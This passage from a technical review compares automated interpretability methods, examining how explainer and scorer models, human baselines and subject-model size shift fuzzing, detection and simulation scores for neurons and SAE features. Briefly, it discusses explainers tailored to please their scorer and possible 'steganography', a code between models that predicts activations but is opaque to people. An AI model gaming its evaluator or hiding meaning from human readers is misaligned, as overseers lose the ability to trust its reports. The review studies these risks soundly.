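| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, detection by 0.04 and simulation by 0.03. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude changes each score by only 0.01, and the fuzzing score falls. The middle half of Llama 70B's fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of a fuzzing median over 500 features is about 0.008, so the fuzzing gain from 8B to 70B is much larger than chance would explain, while the drop from 70B to Claude could be chance.

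Llama 8B's explanations achieve most of the improvement over random explanations that Llama 70B's achieve: 76% on fuzzing, 83% on detection and 90% on simulation. Increasing the number of examples shown to Llama 70B from 10 to 40 per feature raised its fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03 each, at least half the gain from using Llama 70B instead of Llama 8B.

Llama 8B has exactly the same fuzzing and detection medians and quartiles here as in the paper's separate comparison of scorers. That may be coincidence, but if both tables report the same run, some of the drop to 0.70 could be due to the scorer. The simulation ranges are also puzzling. Paulo and colleagues label them as quartiles, and for Llama 70B they run from 0.28 to 0.32, yet the paper describes individual features with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. If the ranges are not quartiles across features, it is hard to judge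 how certain the simulation differences are.

### Why a stronger explainer might stop helping

Paulo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a larger explainer saturates, which would mean that Llama 70B's explanations already convey nearly everything a short description can about these features. But the same simulator reached a simulation score of 0.36 with explanations written by a person and 0.30 with Claude's, so better explanations were possible, unless the person happened to get easier features.

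The scorer may have been the limit. Llama 70B isn't generally capped at 0.76, since with it in both roles the median for features of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection. But it might still fail to use a qualification that Claude adds and Llama leaves out. The embedding scores give this idea some support, because they rise by 0.03 from Llama 70B to Claude, as much as from Llama 8B to Llama 70B. This evidence is only suggestive, because the standard error of the rise to Claude is about 0.013, and an embedding model may score an explanation higher for sharing a topic with the passages even when it is no more accurate.

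The test passages can also hide an improvement, whoever scores them. Take the earlier feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and suppose that the word occurs in one random passage in 200. Among 100 inactive passages, the expected number that contain the word is 0.5. An explanation that names the word and omits the condition therefore loses at most

$$\frac12 \times \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.0025$$

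of balanced accuracy on detection. An explainer that notices the condition has done distinctly better work and gains almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest drawing inactive passages from similar features, which would make precision count for more.

Cues in the test items could also narrow the differences between scores. Chen found that a rule that used only these cues beat the language-model scorers on stored fuzzing runs. But the cues can't account for much here, because random explanations scored 0.51, about chance.

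Paulo and colleagues developed their prompts with Llama 70B and acknowledge that Claude might have written better explanations with prompts optimised for it. The short excerpts may also have limited both models, because an explainer cannot report a pattern that is missing from its excerpts.

The evidence for the plateau also comes from only two models, both released in mid-2024. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, and similar scores from two models of similar strength are poor evidence of what scores stronger models would get. The safest conclusion is that this test, with these prompts, was not sensitive enough to distinguish two good explainers. The human result suggests that the explanations themselves were still improving.

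Van der Ben and colleagues found that Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini had similar mean detection scores as explainers, but the features that ranked highest differed substantially between them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the level of agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, as qualitative researchers do with independent coders. They collected explanations of 16,384 SAE features from Llama, GPT and Gemini models.

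A researcher using Kim and colleagues' system compares the explanations with the passages to decide what caused a failure. The explainers are at fault if the passages share a topic or a word ending that the explanations omit, and the feature is at fault if the passages have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues warn that several explainers can agree because they share a bias. Their three explainers also received different inputs, so the differences between them don't come only from the models.

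### A small explainer trained for the task

An explainer can also become stronger without becoming larger. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce set out to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at an affordable price, which came to about 4.6 cents per neuron. They started with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the quality of its descriptions varied widely between attempts. For one neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", five attempts scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The model and the neuron were the same each time, but the passages in the prompt and the worked example varied, and chance also played a part.

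Choi and colleagues sampled many descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. To see why this helps, suppose an explainer finds the right pattern on one attempt in five. With one attempt it succeeds for 20% of neurons, with three attempts for $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$, and with 25 attempts for more than 99%. Real neurons differ in difficulty, so the actual gains were slower. The average best score followed a power law in the number of attempts, rising quickly at first and slowly later.

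Sampling many descriptions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained the explainer to write high-scoring ones directly. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it on the best one for each neuron. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned version's 50. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the fine-tuned version's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and Llama scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

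A model of the size that came last in Paulo and colleagues' comparison thus outscored a commercial model trained for the same job. Transluce has also published the weights of its explainer and simulator on Hugging Face, so other researchers can use the same versions years later.

The explainer's prompt also affects the quality of its descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote worse descriptions when given the original OpenAI format, with a number after every token, than when given ordinary text with the active tokens highlighted. Asking it to reason step by step also lowered its scores. EleutherAI also found that step-by-step reasoning led Llama 3 70B to dwell on extraneous details and write vaguer explanations, and Paulo and colleagues found no significant benefit from it. All of these models came out before companies routinely trained models to reason at length, so the results for step-by-step reasoning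 may not apply to current ones.

One could object that the training taught Transluce's explainer to please its scorer. The simulator was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from a similar explainer's descriptions, and its scores decided which descriptions the explainer learned from. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator can pick up links between wording and activations that no human reader would see. So for 100 neurons they also used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, prompted in the OpenAI manner, as the simulator. They compared the automated descriptions with those of a human expert:

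| Mean simulation score, 100 neurons | Automated | Human | Neurons where automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B simulator | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted 70B simulator | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

The automated descriptions still scored higher than the human ones when the simulator had never been trained on anything like them. Their lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but it hardly changed as a share of the human score. The descriptions may still be partly tailored to the scorer, but that can't explain their whole advantage.

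### Human explanations as a baseline

Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's in the work of Bills and colleagues, but lower than those from Transluce's explainer. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, human explanations tied with the models' on fuzzing and detection and scored higher on simulation. The studies differed in their units, their models and what the humans had to do.

Four experts at Transluce tried the task, and the one with the highest scores, who was also an author, then described the 100 neurons. This person could test drafts on the fine-tuned simulator and wrote three per neuron on average, taking about 3.6 minutes. The automated explainer had 25 attempts. In the invented example above, where each attempt succeeds one time in five, a person with three attempts would succeed on 49% of neurons, and an equally skilled model with 25 attempts would succeed on 99%. The person's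 real disadvantage was probably smaller, because the drafts were revisions rather than fresh guesses. The result therefore compares a model selecting from 25 descriptions with a person selecting from about three, and it gives no reason to think that a single description from the model would beat a single description from the person.

Most people who write explanations have no simulator to practise on, and they may be aiming for something other than a high score. EleutherAI pointed out that people do not always write explanations to do well on detection and fuzzing, and that explanations people like might need different scores. To check how far the scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.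 This agreement is clear but incomplete, so a person could write an explanation that other people consider better and still get a lower score.

A model may also have an advantage when it writes the text used to test its own explanations. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, in which GPT-3 explains a unit and then writes new text to fit the explanation. The score is how strongly the unit responds to that text. GPT-3's explanations of features in BERT scored higher than human ones, but GPT-3 also wrote the test text for the human explanations, which it had to interpret without having written them.

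"Human level" therefore depends on who wrote the explanations, how many drafts they made and whether they could see the scores. A study that uses it as a reference needs to report all three.

### Does a model explain itself best?

The explainers so far have all read passages of text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead gave the explainer a feature's direction in the subject model. They inserted this vector into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go, and trained the explainer to respond with a description of the feature. If the two models use vectors with different numbers of dimensions, a linear map converts the feature's vector to the size the explainer uses.

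The researchers used this setup to test what they call privileged access, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They trained five models to explain SAE features of the subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions from Neuronpedia, and tested them on 1,550 features held out of the training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each new description matched the Neuronpedia one, from 0 to 1, and the simulation scores all came from one trained simulator. The table's last column gives the correlation between the explainer's and the subject's activation patterns along the same feature directions.

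| Explainer | Match with existing description | Simulation score | Similarity to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 0.762 | 0.451 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.770 | 0.446 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.771 | 0.427 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained beforehand | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map starting at random | 0.639 | 0.395 | |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.00 |

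The 70B model, which is nearly nine times the size of the subject and more capable, did no better than the subject explaining itself, and did clearly worse when its map started out random. Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of the subject's size, also did worse than the subject. But Llama 3 8B, the subject's predecessor, did as well as the subject, and so did the 70B model on simulation once it had a good map, so the explainer does not seem to need to be the same model as the subject. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similarity between the explainer's activations and the subject's. The experiment with the two maps supports this, because a better map between the two sets of vectors recovered most of what the 70B model had lost.

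The existing descriptions are an unreliable standard. The researchers reviewed 100 answers that the judge had marked 0 and attributed only about 27% to the explainer's errors and about 43% to noisy or wrong Neuronpedia descriptions. The simulation column avoids this problem, and there the self-explaining model scored higher (0.451) than the Neuronpedia descriptions it was trained on (0.433).

An explainer's general ability can still matter more than its similarity to the subject model. When Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as the subject, its instruction-tuned variant scored 0.571 for matching the existing descriptions, compared with 0.435 for Gemma 2 9B itself. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.345, barely above the 0.33 from copying the description of the most similar training feature.

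The interaction is clearest in two other tasks, where the explainer predicts how the subject's output will change. In activation patching, the researchers replace some of the subject's activations with those from a different prompt. In the hint task, they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer's full prediction was right.

| Task and subject | Qwen3 8B as explainer | Llama 3.1 8B as explainer |
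|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Removing a hint, Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 63.8% |

In both tasks, each model predicts itself better than the other model does. In the hint task, this reverses the order of the subjects: Qwen looks 27 points easier to explain when Qwen is the explainer, and Llama looks 6 points easier when Llama is the explainer. The hints were worded differently for the two subjects, so neither gap measures only a difference between the subjects. But the wording was the same for both explainers, so it cannot have caused the reversal. These are predictions about interventions rather than descriptions of units, but they still show the kind of reversal that no rescaling of scores can remove.

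### One outside explainer for every subject

Using the same outside model to explain every subject does not make a comparison neutral if the explainer reads vectors. If a researcher trains one 8B model to explain subjects from 1B to 70B in the same family, the explainer's activations will probably resemble those of some subjects more than others. Scores could then peak near the explainer's own size even if all the subjects were equally explainable. Training a good map for each subject would reduce this bias, as it did for Llama 70B, but the remaining bias could still differ across sizes.

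Using each subject model as its own explainer removes the mismatch, but the explainer's strength then changes with the subject's size. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the explainers for Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B each start from the subject's instruction-tuned variant so that the vector dimensions match. This design suits the paper's aim of producing good descriptions and comparing them with those from other methods, but it does not suit a comparison between the two Gemma models.

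Most published scores come from explainers that read text, and the result of Li and colleagues applies much less to them. GPT-4 read tokens and activations from GPT-2 XL, not its internal vectors. Any other model could have read these just as well, so having internals similar to the subject's gave no direct advantage. An explainer might still recognise patterns more easily in a subject with similar training data, but these experiments did not test that for explainers that read text. Using one outside explainer of this kind for subjects of different sizes therefore remains reasonable. Repeating part of the study with an explainer from another family would be an easy way to check this.

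## Experiments that change the scorer and keep the explanation

Giving different scorers the same explanations and test passages is the cleanest test of how much the scorer affects the score, because any consistent difference in scores must come from the scorers. It also takes less work than changing the explainer, because it requires no new explanations.

Bills and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023, using simulators of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better but still fell short of human performance, as measured by human evaluation. If people could have predicted the activations more accurately from the same explanations, some of the low scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons were due to the simulator rather than the neurons or their explanations.

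EleutherAI found that the size of the scorer affects detection and fuzzing scores even when the explanation stays the same. Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores, and scores from models of different sizes were correlated. The researchers suggested that, with more explanations, one could estimate a calibration curve from one scorer to another.

Such a curve can correct for one scorer giving higher scores on average than another, but not for the two scorers ranking the explanations differently.

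### Llama and Claude as scorers

Paulo and colleagues published figures for three scorers reading the same explanations. The table gives the median for each.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Fuzzing and detection scores level off once the scorer reaches 70B parameters, but simulation scores keep rising. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to simulation being the more complex task. A larger scorer gains little on yes-or-no questions if a smaller one already answers them about as well as the explanation allows, but it can still get much better at predicting a number for every token. The embedding score, which uses no language-model judge, was also similar whether the embedding model had 7 billion parameters or the usual 400 million.

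For simulation, the choice of scorer affected the score more than the choice of explainer. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude raised the score by 0.04 when Claude was the scorer and by 0.01 when it was the explainer. Replacing Llama 8B with Claude raised it by 0.07 and 0.04, respectively. Having a person write the explanations instead of Llama 70B also raised the score by 0.07, so someone comparing two papers could easily mistake a change of scorer for an improvement of that size in the explanations.

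The simulation figures cover only 100 features, and their ranges look too narrow to be quartiles across features, so it is hard to say how precise the 0.04 difference is. The simulation method may also have differed between the two models. The faster method gets all the predictions in one pass, but it needs probabilities that providers of closed models do not return, so a researcher using Claude would have to use the slower token-by-token method. If the Llama scores came from the one-pass method, the change of method could account for some of the difference.

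Cost is one reason researchers choose weaker scorers. Paulo and colleagues estimate that token-by-token simulation with Claude would cost about $219,000 for 100,000 features, compared with $676 for fuzzing with Llama 70B.

Llama 70B and Claude give similar median detection scores, but Claude's scores are more spread out. The middle half of Llama's scores runs from 0.63 to 0.85, a width of 0.22, while the middle half of Claude's runs from 0.58 to 0.87, a width of 0.29. If Claude stretches the scale, a gap of 0.05 between two groups of explanations under Llama would become a gap of nearly 0.07 under Claude. The two scorers are roughly interchangeable for measuring average detection scores, but less so for measuring differences between groups.

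### The doubtful row for Llama 8B

The Llama 8B figures are hard to use because, as noted earlier, the fuzzing and detection medians and quartiles are the same in the paper's comparison of explainers. The Llama 70B rows also match, but they should, because both comparisons share the run in which Llama 70B fills both roles. The 8B rows ought to come from different runs, one in which Llama 8B writes the explanations and one in which it scores them. Six figures that agree to two decimal places are difficult to put down to chance. The simulation figures have the same median but different ranges, so they probably do come from separate runs. (The appendix passage on scorers also carries the heading of the passage on explainers, although its text says that the explanations were the same.)

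Suppose both tables report a single run. If Llama 8B only wrote the explanations, the paper has no fuzzing or detection result for a small scorer. If it only scored them, the paper has no such result for a small explainer, and the whole drop of 0.06 in fuzzing comes from the scorer. If it did both, each role contributed to the drop in unknown proportions. EleutherAI's earlier experiment makes it likely that a smaller scorer lowers these scores, but the drops of 0.06 in fuzzing and 0.04 in detection are not safe estimates of how much.

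### A better simulator also changes the order

Paulo and colleagues checked how well simulation scores agreed with four other scores on 100 features, first with Llama 70B as the simulator and then with Claude. One of the four, the surprisal score, measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict passages where the feature is active.

| Rank correlation of simulation with | Llama 70B simulates | Claude simulates |
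|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A rank correlation depends only on order, so Claude must have ranked the features somewhat differently from Llama.

With Claude, the correlation with fuzzing grew by 9% and the one with embedding by half, while the absolute increases were all between 0.06 and 0.08. This is more consistent with Claude being better at something that all the tests measure, such as recognising which passages should activate the feature at all, than with Claude making fewer random errors. Reducing random error in one measure should multiply all its correlations by roughly the same factor. Chen's decomposition supports the same explanation for GPT-2 XL neurons, where most of the gain from a new simulator came from differences between passages. The pattern in the correlations could still be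 due to chance, since it comes from only 100 features.

If this is right, upgrading the simulator will favour subject models with many topic features, as Chen's formula also implies.

### How weak can a scorer be?

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compared a wider range of evaluating models. FADE is a set of four measures of how well a description fits a feature. For two of them, a language model rates how strongly a passage expresses the description (0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly). The method discards the 1s and compares the remaining ratings with the feature's activations. This is close to detection, except that the model rates the text rather than making a prediction about the feature.

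The researchers took existing Neuronpedia descriptions of SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, had six models rate the same passages, and used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. The table shows how often each of the other models gave the same rating as GPT-4o.

| Evaluating model | GPT-4o rated 0 | GPT-4o rated 1 | GPT-4o rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
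| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

Puri and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models give better evaluations, and that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably insufficient. The 1B model is clearly too weak, since it recognised only a fifth of the passages that GPT-4o considered clear examples. Agreement rises by about 7 points on both 0s and 2s between 8B and 70B, so the small scorer in Paulo and colleagues' comparison is near the lower limit of what is usable.

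"Better" here means closer to GPT-4o, not necessarily more correct. The same company made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so some of their agreement may come from similar tendencies.

In the last two rows, GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o more often than Llama 70B did when the concept was absent, but less often when it was clearly present. Among the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 or 2, the 0s outnumber the 2s by twelve to one. GPT-4o mini agrees with GPT-4o on 92% of these passages and Llama 70B on 89%. Balanced accuracy, which counts the two kinds of passage equally, puts Llama 70B ahead, at 91% against 86%. Which of the two is the stronger scorer therefore depends on the mix of test passages, and a single ranking of models by strength can't predict whether a particular change of scorer will raise or lower a score.

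### Agreement between the judges of 2026

Several recent papers repeat their evaluation with another model to check that their conclusions don't depend on the judge. They report high agreement, but the judging tasks are quite different from paper to paper.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, scored descriptions with a form of detection. For each SAE, they took 128 features of Gemma 2 2B. An explainer described each feature from 15 passages, and GPT-5-mini then used the description to predict which of 15 new passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. They repeated the scoring with GPT-5 and said they changed only the judge, which implies that the descriptions stayed the same.

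The correlation between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across the five types of SAE in the study. GPT-5, the larger model, gave a lower average for every type, by between 0.002 and 0.009, and the order of the five types was the same with both judges. The averages were around 0.92, so GPT-5 had little room to give higher scores.

The unchanged order of the five types is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of them scored within 0.012 of one another under GPT-5-mini. When Jin and colleagues trained these four again from five random starting points, their averages all fell between 0.929 and 0.932, a range smaller than the uncertainty in each average. Most of the original order probably came from which features happened to be in the sample, and both judges reproduced it because they scored the same sample. The matching order is good evidence that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 judge descriptions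 similarly, but weaker evidence that they would agree on a difference between two models.

In the same paper, three people repeated the task on 30 features, writing their own descriptions and making their own predictions. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores averaged only 0.74. With 15 test passages per feature and a typical score above 0.9, most features have one error or none, so a single answer can move a feature far up or down the ranking.

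The scorer's instructions also matter. Jin and colleagues told their scorer not to interpret the explanation too specifically. A scorer that follows this instruction will accept a slightly inaccurate explanation, while one that applies the explanation literally will give it a lower score. Two equally capable models could differ in how literally they apply an explanation, and so could the same model with two different prompts.

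In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges how a feature affects the subject model's output. For the Output score, the researchers amplify a feature and list the tokens that become more or less likely. The judge then marks which tokens fit the description. For the Functional score, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the description connects the text that activates the feature with the output it promotes. Neither score is among the three in this reference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote and judged descriptions of 250 features. GPT-5.6-Sol then judged the same descriptions from the same evidence, without seeing the first verdicts.

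| | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Same pass or fail decision | 87.1% | 80.4% |
| Rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Average size of the difference | 0.13 | 0.53 (on a scale of 1 to 5) |

Agreement on pass or fail can be high by chance when most items pass. At least 80% of the features passed on the Functional score under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 80% of the features at random, the two scorers would have agreed on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them. The observed agreement of 80.4% is higher, but not by much.

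DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Functional scores agreed more closely with those of two human researchers (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78) than with GPT-5.6-Sol's. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgement is closer to people's than to the other model's. The researchers rated 40 features that Liu and colleagues had chosen to include low, middling and high scores, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach.

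In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate 75 features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each feature, the models read the 15 passages that activated it most strongly, rated from 1 to 5 how coherent the passages were as a group, and proposed a label of a few words. They did not know which type of SAE the feature came from. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.74. The models had no explanations to score and had to find the pattern themselves, so their task was closer to explaining than to scoring. Their agreement suggests that similar features are easy to interpret for models from two companies, but it does not show how much a detection or simulation score would change if one model replaced the other.

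### Why agreement within one model is not enough

A high correlation between two scorers is reassuring if the aim is to rank the features of one subject model. It doesn't show that the scorers treat small and large models equally, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. In an invented example, two scorers each rate three units from a small subject model and three from a large one.

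| Unit | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, unit 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Small model, unit 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Small model, unit 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Large model, unit 1 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Large model, unit 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Large model, unit 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The new scorer adds 0.02 to the score of every unit in the small model and 0.15 to the score of every unit in the large one, so the correlation between the scorers is exactly 1 within each model. The old scorer rates the large model 0.10 below the small one, and the new scorer rates it 0.03 above. A researcher who compared the scorers on either model alone would have found a perfect correlation and missed this reversal. Even across all six units, the correlation is 0.93, because the units within each model differ from one another far more than the two models do.

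In the published checks, Jin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Puri and colleagues all compared scorers on features of Gemma 2 2B, and Mendoza-Smith used Pythia-70M. Their correlations, however high, don't show whether changing the scorer would shift scores for a 2B model and a 70B model by the same amount. Testing this requires giving both scorers units from both subject models and comparing the average change in score for each subject model.

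There are reasons to expect that changing the scorer will affect scores for some subject models more than others. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might describe a feature for a concept in English text as representing the concept itself, but describe the same feature in another language as specific to that language. If a larger subject model has more features for other languages, a scorer that is worse at those languages would lower its scores more. Features that need expert knowledge could have the same effect. A small scorer may be able to define "legal terms" but still fail to recognise an argument about jurisdiction, even when the explanation is good.

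### Does a scorer favour its own family?

Liu and colleagues added GPT-5.6-Sol as a second judge because earlier research on language models as judges had found that a model can be biased when it evaluates its own output. But they report only the average size of the differences between the two judges, not their direction, so readers can't tell from these figures whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated its own descriptions more generously than GPT-5.6-Sol did.

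Favouritism towards familiar prose is a smaller risk for simulation, detection and fuzzing than for a rating such as the Functional score. A judge can give an explanation 4 out of 5 because its prose is familiar. But a detection scorer has to predict which passages activate the feature, and those predictions are checked against the subject model's activations, so favouring an explanation doesn't make them more accurate.

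A scorer trained on data similar to the explainer's might understand its explanations better. For example, if the explainer uses "function words" to mean a particular set of words, such a scorer might be more likely to interpret the phrase the same way. At the extreme, the two models could share a code that predicts activations but means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this concern steganography, and report that Bills and colleagues tested for it by checking whether people preferred the explanations that scored well. People did, which rules out the extreme case for GPT-4, but a smaller advantage is still possible.

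To measure a family advantage, a researcher needs at least two explainers and two scorers in every combination. With $S(e, s)$ as the average score for explainer $e$ and scorer $s$, and L and C for Llama and Claude, the advantage is

$$\big[S(\mathrm{C},\mathrm{C}) - S(\mathrm{L},\mathrm{C})\big] - \big[S(\mathrm{C},\mathrm{L}) - S(\mathrm{L},\mathrm{L})\big].$$

The first bracket is Claude's lead as an explainer when Claude scores, and the second is its lead when Llama scores. Subtracting one from the other removes any general difference in explanation quality or scorer ability.

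Paulo and colleagues' two comparisons supply three of the four numbers, assuming that the scorers all read Llama 70B's explanations:

| Simulation score | Llama 70B scores | Claude scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B explains | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Claude explains | 0.30 | |

Neither comparison uses Claude as both explainer and scorer. If models gain nothing from scoring explanations written by their own family, that pairing would score about 0.34, with 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.73 for detection. Scores clearly above these would mean that models use explanations from their own family more effectively. They would also suggest that explainers' scores levelled off partly because Llama 70B used Claude's explanations less effectively than Claude would have.

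None of the scorer comparisons described here ran all four combinations of two explainers and two scorers, so they don't test whether a model scores its own explanations higher in simulation, detection or fuzzing. The closest evidence is a hint from FADE, in which Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to evaluate descriptions by several explainers. GPT-4o mini's own descriptions tied with those of Llama 3.3 70B on the two measures that rely on rating passages, at 0.78 and 0.70, but led by 0.58 to 0.54 on clarity. To measure clarity, the evaluating model writes new passages from the description and the researchers check whether these activate the feature, so this score depends most on how that model understands the wording. GPT-4o mini may also have written more precise descriptions. Repeating the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B as the evaluating model would show whether the lead comes from the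 descriptions themselves or from using the same model to write and evaluate them.

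## Studies that vary the size of the model being explained

### Neurons in larger models scored lower

In 2023, Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject model while keeping the explainer and the simulator the same. Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. A change of evaluator can't explain this drop. Larger language models have both more layers and more neurons in each layer, so the result doesn't show which aspect of size lowers the score.

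OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores did fall with depth. This can explain the trend with model size only if scores depend on the number of layers below a neuron, not just on its relative position in the model. If, to use invented numbers, neurons in the first layer average 0.30 and each further layer lowers the average by 0.005, a model with 12 layers averages 0.27 and one with 48 layers averages 0.18, even though the sixth layer scores the same in both. If scores instead fell steadily from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last in both models, each model would average 0.20 and depth would not explain the trend. Comparing the two models' sixth layers, and then their middle layers, would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

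Other work gives mixed evidence on the effect of depth. SASC, the method in which GPT-3 writes the test text, also gave lower scores in the later layers of BERT. But Paulo and colleagues found that scores for SAE features of Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. Later layers may therefore be harder to explain through their neurons but not through SAE features.

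Even if depth accounts for the trend, it is still unclear why neurons in later layers are harder to explain. Their behaviour may be more complex. OpenAI says its method is limited by neurons that no short description could capture and by neurons for concepts that people have no words for. Neurons in later layers may also be more polysemantic. Or GPT-4 may have been too weak to describe neurons that a better explainer could describe well.

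The easiest suspicion to test is that GPT-4's limitations explain part of the gap in scores between small and large models (the interaction discussed earlier). If the gap shrinks when a much stronger evaluator scores the same neurons, those limitations were part of the cause.

One could test whether the neurons serve several purposes by sorting each neuron's excerpts by topic and having the explainer describe each group separately. A neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text would then get three good descriptions instead of one poor one. Another test would be to score SAE features from the same models, because an SAE is meant to separate the purposes mixed together in a neuron. If neuron scores fell as models got larger while feature scores held steady, this mixing would be the likely cause.

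Complexity is harder to isolate, and it would help to have a measure of it that doesn't depend on an evaluator. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a simple one for SAE features. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on vocabulary item $v$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

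A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. Researchers could compare neurons of equal entropy in a small and a large model to see whether the gap in scores disappears. That still wouldn't distinguish a neuron that responds to one complex concept from one that responds to several unrelated concepts, because both spread their activation over many tokens.

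*Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes a small experiment relevant to mixing. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model, then used each description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. In ordinary models, accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.605 to 0.667 as the width setting increased from 1 to 4 to 32. The 95% interval for the narrowest model is 0.51 to 0.61, so the increase from the narrowest to the widest is probably real. At the largest width, a model that lets only a few neurons be active at once scored 0.866.

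So enlarging a model by widening it made its neurons easier to explain, the opposite of what Bills and colleagues found. A wider layer can spread its features over more neurons, so each neuron should mix fewer of them. Ordinary large models are wider too, but they also have more layers and more to represent, and either could outweigh the benefit of extra neurons.

### SAE features from models of different families

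In 2024, EleutherAI found that explanations of SAE features from Llama 3 8B scored lower than explanations of features from GPT-2, with Llama 3 70B as explainer and scorer for both. The researchers suggested that the Llama features might need more complex explanations, or that the Llama SAE's expansion factor (the number of features divided by the length of the activation vector) might have been too small. Only the first reason concerns the subject model, so this result may only appear to repeat the one for neurons.

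GPT-2's SAE had about 132,000 features for a vector of 768 numbers, or roughly 170 per number. Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an SAE with the same ratio would need about 700,000 features. With fewer, each feature has to cover more of what the model represents, and a feature that covers several loosely related things is harder to describe.

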